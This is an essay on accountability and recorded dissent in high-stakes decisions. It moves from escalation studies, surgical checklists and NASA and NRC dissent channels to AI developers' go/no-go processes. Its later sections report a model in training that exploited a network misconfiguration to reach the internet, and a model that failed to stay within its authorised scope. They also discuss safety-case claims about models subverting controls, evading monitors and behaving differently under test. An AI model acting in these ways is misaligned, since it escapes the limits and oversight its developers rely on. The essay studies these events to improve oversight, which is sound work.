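A signature makes someone answerable. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested how that affects people's choices by having students divide a beer company's marketing money between two products after the one they had first backed did badly. Students who expected others to judge how they decided put less into the failing product than those who expected others to judge the result. Someone who has to answer for a bad result can still hope to rescue it by spending more. A 2021 replication failed, so the finding is fragile.

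Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under special conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and is more interested in how they decide than in what they decide. It also matters that they do not know the audience's view, because otherwise they tend to tell it what it wants to hear. People who learn of the audience only after committing themselves mostly look for arguments to defend the position they took.

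An executive who first sees the approval form on launch morning meets almost none of these conditions. By then, they have already announced the date, and everyone knows what answer the chief executive wants. A company would do better to name the signer months before launch and tell that person who will question their reasoning. This is an extrapolation, since most of the experiments used students on short tasks with little at stake.

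Judging people on results has advantages too. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. The forecasters found out fairly soon whether they were right, but an executive who recklessly approves a one-in-20 chance of disaster will usually see a good result and may wrongly conclude that the approval was sound.

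### What surgical checklists show about formal confirmation

Hospitals have tried formal confirmation on a large scale with the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. Staff confirm items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity and the part of the body to be operated on.

Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients before with 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so other changes at the time may have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

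David Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, that had begun to use checklists under a provincial policy. They compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital started with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but not the near-halving of deaths that Haynes's team had found.

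Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in the same journal that the Ontario checklist had probably failed because staff were not really using it. The hospitals had reported almost complete compliance, but ticking a box is easy, and he thought a team needs time and training to change how it works. This defence needs separate evidence of how staff behave, because otherwise any hospital whose results did not improve could be said to have used the checklist badly.

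Stephanie Russ and colleagues (2015) watched hundreds of checks in English operating rooms. On average, staff went through about two thirds of the items. At least one team member was absent in more than 40% of cases, and in more than 70% the staff did not pause or concentrate on the check. A Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) also supports Leape, in a different way. Surgical departments in two hospitals introduced the checklist in random order, with training, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell overall, but that could have been chance.

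Leape is probably right that a confirmation helps mainly when people stop and attend to it, although the eight-hospital study may also have exaggerated the benefit. Ontario's experience is discouraging for an AI developer because the easiest kind of confirmation to introduce is the kind Ontario had, ordered from above and with a high rate of completed forms.

### Signatures that add little

Inattention gets worse when people sign in bulk. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the American lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute in a normal working month. He admitted that he had not checked them. Lawrence Mulloy, who issued six waivers in a row at NASA, had thought far more about the shuttle's seals than Stephan had about any one foreclosure, but by the sixth waiver he may have found it hard to treat the question as open.

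Adding signatures may not help. Suppose one careful reviewer would catch 80% of serious faults. A company replaces that reviewer with three people, each of whom assumes the other two are reading closely and so catches only 30%. Together they catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. After an accident, each can also say that the others approved the release. The company can keep all three if it tells each one what to check, such as the security tests or the limits on users, and makes a fourth person responsible for the whole release.

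That person may have reasons of their own to say yes. Griffin was responsible for finishing the space station by 2010 as well as for safety, so he may have leaned towards launching. He was also better placed than O'Connor or Scolese to weigh a lost shuttle against an unfinished station, and he mentioned the schedule openly, so listeners could allow for it. Someone judged only on accidents would lean against launching, because they couldn't be blamed for an accident if the flight didn't happen. An AI company executive who signs a release may have a bonus that depends on the launch date, and people who read the approval a year later won't know about the bonus unless someone has recorded it.

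## Decision logs and recorded dissent

A decision log is a dated record of what an organisation decided, who decided it, what evidence they used and what objections they overruled. A signature shows who approved a step, but later readers also need to know what that person knew. Before the Challenger launch, Lucas read Thiokol's signed recommendation to fly, which did not mention that the company's engineers still disagreed.

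To write an entry, someone has to state the question being decided, and people who thought they agreed may find they had different questions in mind. The entry also records the scope of the approval, so anyone who wants to add users can compare the request with what was originally approved instead of with last week's deployment. Recorded objections can still be read after the people who raised them have left.

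If an entry includes a forecast, people can later check it against what happened. A written forecast is more reliable than memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. With enough entries, a company can also check how good its judgment is in general. Suppose an executive is 90% sure, in each of 20 entries, that losses will stay under a limit. If that confidence is justified, losses should exceed the limit in about two cases. Assuming the cases are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that they would exceed it in six or more, so an executive with six such cases is probably overconfident.

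### One decision, recorded two ways

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads and pays small businesses' invoices. The company has tried the agent with 200 users and wants to offer it to 20,000.

| Part of the entry | What the company wrote |
|---|---|
| Question | May the agent pay invoices of up to £500 each for 20,000 businesses, up from 200, from 14 June to 31 August 2027? |
| Options | (a) Refuse, and stay at 200. (b) Go to 2,000. (c) Go to 20,000 with the agent as it is. (d) Go to 20,000, but make the customer confirm any payment to an account the agent has not paid before. |
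| Evidence | Trial, 12 April to 23 May: the agent paid 18,000 invoices, nine of them wrongly. Six of the nine payments went to new accounts. We recovered all the money. At this rate, 20,000 users would mean about 150 wrong payments a week, though with only nine cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 285. Security test, 25 May: the agent paid six of 300 forged invoices. Repeat test with option (d), 1 June: it asked for confirmation of all 300. Not tested: whether customers notice a forgery. |
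| Decider | Helen Marsh, chief operating officer, 3 June 2027. She chose (d). Part of her bonus depends on user numbers. |
| Objection from Owen Tait, security tester | "Nobody was trying to rob the 200 customers in the trial. Somebody will try with 20,000. Confirmation only helps if people read what they're confirming, and we haven't checked. Stay at 200 until we have." |
| Marsh's reply | "He may be right. I accept the risk because the limit is £500 and we will refund anyone who is cheated." |
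| Objection from Dana Kovac, head of support | "We got all nine payments back because two of us rang the banks the same afternoon. I can't do that for 150 a week." |
| Marsh's reply | "Agreed. See conditions." |
| Forecast | Marsh's best guess is 50 wrong payments a week, if customers catch those going to new accounts. She is 90% sure there will be fewer than 100. |
| Conditions | Customers cannot turn confirmation off. Four more support staff start before 14 June, or the launch waits. A higher payment limit, a new tool or a new model needs a new decision. |
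| Expiry | 31 August 2027. Without a renewal, the agent stops paying invoices for everyone except the original 200 users. |
| Findings that would reverse the decision | 100 or more wrong payments in a week; more than ten customers confirming forged invoices; any payment to a new account without confirmation. After any of these, Tait or Kovac can return the agent to 200 users the same day. |

Marsh may have decided badly. Tait's objection is strong because the evidence doesn't show whether customers will look at what they confirm. But by August the company will know how many forged invoices customers confirmed, and nobody will be able to claim that Tait only asked for a better filter.

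The minutes of the same meeting could instead have read: "Pilot results were positive. Some security and support concerns were noted and will be managed. The group agreed to proceed to wider rollout."

In October, a new manager finds that the agent has 45,000 users and a £5,000 payment limit, and that customers can turn confirmation off. The manager can't tell whether any of this exceeds what the group approved, because the minute leaves out the number of users, the payment limit and the end date. The manager also can't tell who made the decision, whether anybody proposed staying at 200, or which test results they had seen. The minute records Tait's advice to wait only as a "concern", and does the same with Kovac's warning about staff, which Marsh had made a condition of the launch. If wrong payments have reached 120 a week, the manager has no forecast to compare them with and no agreed number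 at which to stop.

Organisations sometimes record the options they rejected. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a decision memo on the independence of the agency's engineers, lists "status quo" among the options and marks with an asterisk where the final choice differed from the original recommendation after managers had read people's comments.

### The form programmers use

Programmers have a short form for such entries, called an architecture decision record. The software engineer Michael Nygard proposed it in a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. It covers choices that are hard to change later, such as which database a program will use. In a page or two, developers give the decision a title and describe its context, the choice, its status, and its consequences, including the bad ones. They number the records and keep them with the code. If they change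 their minds, they write a new record and mark the old one as superseded, so the earlier reasoning stays on record.

Nygard worried that newcomers who find a puzzling old decision can only accept or reverse it blindly. An AI company's engineers may face the same problem, and many will know his format for recording decisions. But it has no field for objections or an expiry date, because a choice of database normally stands until somebody replaces it. An approval to release a model to more users should lapse, so its record needs an expiry date.

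Software teams often don't keep up the habit of recording decisions. Buchgeher and colleagues (2023) looked for decision records in projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that about half of the projects with any records had five or fewer.

### Who has to answer a dissent at NASA

A field for objections helps only if somebody fills it in. Some organisations have formal channels that oblige a manager to respond. NASA's *NID 7120 148*, the agency's current rules for space projects, gives a team member three choices: agree, disagree but support the decision, or raise a formal dissent. If there is time, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. Management must document its decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the head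 of NASA.

The rules set no deadline for answering a dissent. When an engineer or safety official with independent authority dissents, the project manager may "proceed at risk" while the appeal continues, but must inform the next level up. A formal dissent therefore does not stop the work by itself, just as the two no-go votes before STS-121 did not.

It is hard to tell how well the channel works. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a 2023 seminar for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner described disputes that drag on after a manager has accepted a risk, because the people who disagree never file a dissent that would force a resolution. They called this the most common form of what engineers there call "churn". Staff may hesitate to file because a dissent seems such a serious step. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, guidance from the 2000s, warned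 them that it was "a big deal". NASA forbids retribution, but the Starliner interviews showed that a ban doesn't make people feel safe.

### The nuclear regulator's two channels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has separate channels for disagreeing with decisions it is still making and decisions it has already made. An employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence. Under a directive from NRC (2020), the employee explains their reasons in writing, proposes alternatives, and can ask for a written evaluation. A coordinator then summarises the issues, and the employee marks up the summary until the two agree on it. A senior manager above the official who will sign the document must approve the response. The official normally can't sign until this process is finished, so the default is to stop, unlike at NASA.

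The coordinator also sends the form to everyone else who has to agree to the document, so the objection reaches people other than the manager who wants the document signed. They can withdraw their agreement after reading the form. An employee can instead ask to be taken off the list of people who must agree. A supervisor must tell the signer why, but the employee's name no longer appears on the official copy, and the non-concurrence rules stop applying.

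According to the directive from NRC (2023), an employee can challenge a position the agency has already adopted by filing a differing professional opinion. A panel reviews the opinion, and an office director, a regional administrator or a deputy makes the decision and gives reasons. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. An employee who wants confidentiality can have a manager submit the opinion.

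Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the two channels about ten times a year or less, although the NRC makes thousands of decisions. Non-concurrences used to take 59 business days, and the goal for differing opinions was 135, which the agency sometimes missed. In March 2026, it set new goals of 11 to 15 days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing opinions. It also plans to spend more effort on disputes that matter more for safety and to let the staff assigned to a case work on nothing else.

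Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also called for faster handling of differing opinions and for ways to settle them without escalation. Faster answers could help dissenters too, since an answer after six months is often useless. The risk is that managers must judge an issue's importance before anybody has examined it properly, when a warning like Boisjoly's can look minor. The agency has tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 days, but two cases show only that it can be quick.

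In a paper asking the commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff disclosed that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors would decide which findings were more than minor. The commissioners approved changes to those criteria in March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The objection did not stop the change, but unlike the senior NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch, the commissioners had been told that someone objected.

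Fear of retaliation is better documented than retaliation itself. The agency's study of reprisal, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports that about a third of staff surveyed in 2015 thought using these channels hurt a career, while about half didn't know. About 15% would not use them, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. In 2010, the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings just after filing a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the cause.

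The study found no conclusive evidence of widespread reprisal in its data. Dave Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the regulator, disagreed. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) published a leaked page that the agency had blacked out. According to the page, everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledged that only one person might have answered. His better argument was that the agency's own definition of a chilling effect requires only that people expect reprisal, and its surveys showed that some did.

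### Published dissents at the Federal Reserve

The committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes its members' dissents. On the afternoon of each vote, it announces the decision, names anyone who voted against it and states the policy they preferred. It publishes minutes with the dissenters' reasons three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. Nobody has to respond to the dissents, since the decision has already been made.

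In July 2025, two Fed governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted to cut rates when the majority kept them unchanged. Two days later, they published statements warning that the job market was weakening. The same day, government statisticians reduced their estimates of job growth in May and June by a total of 258,000, and in September the committee cut rates. Outsiders could check their dissent against events, though one good forecast proves little. President Trump, who had appointed both governors to the board, had also been demanding cuts, so critics could question their motives.

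There is little documented retaliation against members for dissenting. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and by law the president can remove them only for cause. Members do face milder social pressure. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, described an unwritten limit of about two dissents at a meeting, beyond which members would seem to be in revolt against the chair. Three members dissented in December 2025, so the limit is not firm. A tester at an AI company has neither a vote nor a 14-year term, and is in a position much closer to that of an NRC engineer.

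### How a log can fail

People can write an entry after they have made up their minds, and choose the evidence and rejected options to support their decision. A system that locks each entry and dates later additions prevents backdating, but it doesn't prevent this selection. It helps more to have someone who prefers another option write up the evidence and rejected options, and to specify before the results arrive which findings would reverse the decision. Writing down reasons may also tie people more closely to a choice, as the earlier research on escalation suggested, so a different person should probably handle the renewal.

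A minute-taker may soften an objection without meaning to, because a polite summary is shorter and upsets nobody. One remedy is to let the dissenter write the objection, as the NRC does. The NRC also reasonably asks staff to be succinct and to avoid anything "derogatory, inappropriate, or otherwise unprofessional", but a nervous engineer could take this as a reason to drop a sentence such as "this could kill someone". NASA's joint account shows readers which facts both sides accept, but a junior engineer may have to negotiate the wording with a senior manager. Each side should therefore also be able to attach a page that the other cannot edit.

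Fear of lawsuits can stop people from writing things down. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Sutskever wrote his memo about Altman for a few directors, and he later had to answer questions about it under oath from Musk's lawyers. A tester who knows this may prefer to raise a worry in conversation. In August 2024, the judge in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly criticised the company for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail. For years, Google had let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours by default, and employees had copied lawyers into messages without really seeking legal advice.

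A missing record can also count against a developer in court. In another case against Google, brought by the games company Epic, the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. A developer with a careful log entry can show that it took a risk seriously, but the same entry will prove that it knew about the risk. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about which matters more to a jury.

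One compromise is to protect drafts and early discussion but keep the final entry. A 2005 American statute does something similar for hospitals, shielding certain reports they send to patient safety organisations but leaving the patient's original medical record open to discovery. A company cannot create such protection for itself. Its talks with lawyers about legal advice are privileged, but the underlying facts are not, and it must keep relevant drafts once it expects a lawsuit. Protection can also hide too much. The NRC blacked out parts of its reprisal study, relying partly on an exemption for internal deliberations.

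Publishing records of deliberations has mixed effects even without lawsuits. In 1993, the Fed agreed to publish transcripts of its rate-setting meetings, which most members had not known existed. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) also found more conformity among less experienced members, but these members came better prepared, with more data, and on balance seemed to gain influence. The five-year delay before publication did not remove the pressure to conform, so an AI company should not expect a promise of delayed publication to make its staff candid.

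Finally, a log can fail because nobody reads it. A company can attach the original entry to each renewal request and require the decision-maker to answer any objections in it again. It can also require full entries only for steps that add many users or new capabilities, since staff who must fill in 12 fields to change a button will soon fill them in carelessly.

### Do logs improve decisions?

There is very little direct evidence that decision logs improve high-stakes choices. No published study seems to have compared the quality of those choices in organisations that keep logs and in similar ones that don't. The argument for logs rests mostly on cases where a record was missing, and people investigate those cases because something went wrong.

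The NRC has had formal dissent channels for decades and still can't measure their effect on decisions. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about them. The agency's tracking data could confirm only the complaints about delay, because it didn't cover the rest. More dissents could mean that staff felt safer raising them or that decisions had got worse. Harrison compared the agency with NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, and none of the three had any measure of performance beyond staff surveys. Interviewees widely agreed that the NRC should keep its channels even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve an answer, which is a good reason to have them but not evidence that they make reactors safer.

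A small experiment offers some support for writing down the reasons for decisions. Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006) gave 50 master's students software design problems in which the requirements had changed. Students who could use documented reasons for the earlier design made better decisions than those who could not, and took no longer. The experiment involved good records, a clear task and no launch date, so the result may not carry over to a company arguing about whether to release a model.

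A developer could gather better evidence by requiring a full decision-log entry for a random half of its routine updates, then counting how many updates in each half caused an incident or had to be withdrawn. After a few hundred updates, it might find a difference in ordinary faults, but disasters would be too rare to compare.

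## How AI developers now decide whether to go to the next stage

Large AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous, the safeguards those capabilities require and who approves a release. OpenAI has described its process in three documents, each of which leaves something different to its managers' discretion. It is harder to tell how its rivals compare, even for OpenAI. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI has said it had to decide to pause training its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

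### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, written mostly in December 2023. The group was to help the company's leaders and directors prepare for safety decisions and to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, describes the group's members as leaders from different parts of the company who recommend the level and type of safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a delegate makes the go or no-go decision on deployment. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without one, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning.

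*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the Future of Life Institute, recommends ending OpenAI leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). This would give the SAG something close to a veto, but if leadership also picked the members, it could appoint people likely to agree with it. A smaller change would be to require leadership to overrule the group in writing, as British ministers must when they overrule their officials on spending. OpenAI's promise to document the SAG's reasoning doesn't cover leadership's reasons for rejecting the group's advice.

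OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet determined what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so its rule was to halt further development of such a model until it had.

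OpenAI's conditions for letting its own staff use a model depend on the type of danger. A model that reaches High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal deployment. For a model that reaches High for self-improvement, the listed requirement is security controls, which mainly stop outsiders from stealing it. That seems the wrong way round, because a model that is good at AI research would do much of its work inside the company. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment as a potential further requirement for any High model, once it can measure how well models carry out long tasks alone.

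On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also covers the risk of smaller disasters, in which a single incident kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

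Its most useful addition is a requirement that OpenAI document, before deploying a model, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". In the invented company's trial, such a document might have read, "We tested the model only in chat, so this approval no longer holds if it can read web pages or email." The engineer who turned on web browsing in week five could have checked it. But advice from the SAG and outside experts informs the document only "as available and appropriate", so staff could complete it without any such advice.

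OpenAI also puts some of the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a score high enough to cause concern does not prove that it has, so staff make the final judgement from all the evidence. Two careful people could therefore disagree about the same results, which makes it more important to know who decided and why.

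The third document is OpenAI's statement of 18 November 2026. In it, the company requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage, while staff "may" take the resulting determinations to the SAG.

| Matter | What OpenAI's rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate decides on deployment. | The board may reverse the decision. |
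| Advice | Staff carry out a safety review before a model advances a stage. | Staff may take the determination to the SAG, and leadership may act without the group. |
| Written reason | The company documents why it accepts the remaining risk and what would undermine that reasoning. | The SAG and outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate". |
| Disagreement | The company documents the SAG's decision and reasoning. | Leadership may reject the group's recommendation. |
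| Internal use | High cyber models need safeguards for large-scale internal use. Critical models need them during development. | The 2026 framework's risk assessment covers internal use only in some cases. |
| No decision | A model without a safety review stays at its present stage. | A rule about stages does not cover changes within a stage, such as more users or new tools. |

The default between stages is therefore to stop, a safeguard Microsoft seems to have lacked when it tested GPT-4 in India. But all five changes at the invented company happened within one stage, external deployment, so a review between stages would have caught none of them. OpenAI's best protection against that kind of drift is probably its written list of conditions that would undermine an approval, provided somebody rereads it before each change.

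These rules may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI seems not to have published a finished replacement by the start of December, so the April 2025 version is still the standard for judging its decisions.

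### Safety cases for training

The Preparedness Framework deals mainly with deployment, but the attack on Hugging Face began during testing. OpenAI now wants a go or no-go decision earlier, based on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", which doesn't mean that OpenAI already required it. The paper also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that OpenAI can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. By 18 November,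 OpenAI had introduced a safety case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of that day's statement. OpenAI expected the process to slow its releases.

Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, is going to examine four claims at OpenAI that show what such an argument might look like. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke it into doing so, that it has not tried to during internal use, and that people could detect any plan to do so from the model's reasoning.

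Suppose a safety case relies on all four claims, and a reviewer is 90% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the reviewer should be only about 66% (0.9⁴) sure of the whole argument. In practice they are not independent, since a model whose training never pushed it towards subversion is less likely to attempt it in tests. The last claim is also partly a backup in case the others are wrong. A good safety case has to explain how its parts depend on one another, which a list of test results doesn't do.

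The decision to move a model from research to internal deployment deserves particular care because the model gains much more access. According to IT之家, OpenAI keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet and behind several layers of isolation. After internal deployment, employees can connect the model to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. Customers don't see this step and nobody announces it, so people could easily treat it as routine.

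OpenAI has also made it quicker to stop a model that is already running. A system it calls the Control Room can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch. But a faster switch will not help much if people take a day to notice a problem, or if the person who notices isn't sure they are allowed to use it.

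### Astra and its successor

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had warned in August 2026 that the model might reach that level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It began releasing the model two days later, according to AFP.

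The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. The company had also added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, Constantin reports. A company that only wanted the appearance of a safeguard would have looked for one that used less computing.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept to its 2025 rule that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. But the rule takes effect when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not find that Astra had reached it until 1 September, when it also set out the safeguards that Critical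 capabilities required. The requirement to halt therefore took effect at the same time as OpenAI set the conditions for ending the halt. OpenAI would have been in a stronger position if it had published the safeguards before it knew how capable Astra was. In its defence, nobody could have written a detailed standard for such a model in 2025 without guessing what it would be able to do.

OpenAI made the opposite choice about the next version. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Preparedness thresholds measure a model's capabilities, not the kind of tendency that apparently made GPT-6.1 Astra fail, so somebody had to judge that the failure was bad enough to stop the launch. OpenAI mentioned the decision again in its November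 statement, where it reflects well on the company as an example of restraint.

OpenAI also made a no-go decision about training that September. On the 20th, a model in training exploited a badly configured part of the network's address system and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI's staff can stop a project than anything written in a framework, although the company was facing investigations after the Hugging Face attack and had more reason than usual to be careful.

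Anthropic also made an explicit choice about scope when it gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release in 2026. After a first go or no-go decision like this, a developer still has to decide who may widen the group and on what evidence. If nobody settles that in advance, account managers can widen the group one customer at a time, as they did in the invented company.

### Stopping while rivals carry on

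Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

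A serious argument for this change is that if the most cautious developer stops alone, the others will overtake it, and the most dangerous models will then come from less cautious companies. But at most one developer can have a significant lead. If every company adopted Anthropic's condition, those without such a lead would keep going however bad their safeguards were, and if the leaders were level, nobody would stop. The default at a review point would then depend on rivals' progress, which is not evidence of whether the model is safe.

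The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. It praises Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and welcomes its commitment to outside audits, but asks the company to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. Numbers would make it harder to argue about a threshold after seeing the results, as long as someone can measure them.

A company can still pause without having pledged to. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incident. This delay is harder to interpret than OpenAI's 11-day pause, which followed a particular event. Both suggest that competition has not made stopping impossible for either company.

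Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI has found harder as its models improve.

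The company suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model always gave the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. This measure would let developers track progress on a continuous scale and agree in advance on the point where they must stop and show their safeguards.

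But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. He also says it misses improvements from techniques such as reasoning step by step, so a model could become much more dangerous with almost the same score. According to InfoCom, the figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and for now it binds nobody, including OpenAI.

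### What embedded assessors can see

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can discover by testing the model. A model may also detect a test and behave differently.

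In September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first pilots, with four organisations. OpenAI hopes to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the assessments' independence.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. In a six-week pilot starting in December, Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers,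 so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an inspector.

This is much more than outsiders had before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers got six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, and that there was so much material they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. The three researchers had 18 working days between them, compared with roughly 500 for the six people from Apollo if they all work full time for four months.

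Transluce has the most relevant access for answering a question such as "why did OpenAI approve this step?" It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff can read safety case documents, the transcripts of many past tests and the models' unedited reasoning. They could find out, for instance, that a safety case relied on a test that was too easy. They can also ask for more access. OpenAI decides whether to give it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

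Still, a safety case presents the argument that won and may leave out an objection that somebody made in a chat and then withdrew. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boisjoly opposed the Challenger launch, but the fax that approved it did not mention his opposition, so an assessor who saw only the final paperwork would have missed it.

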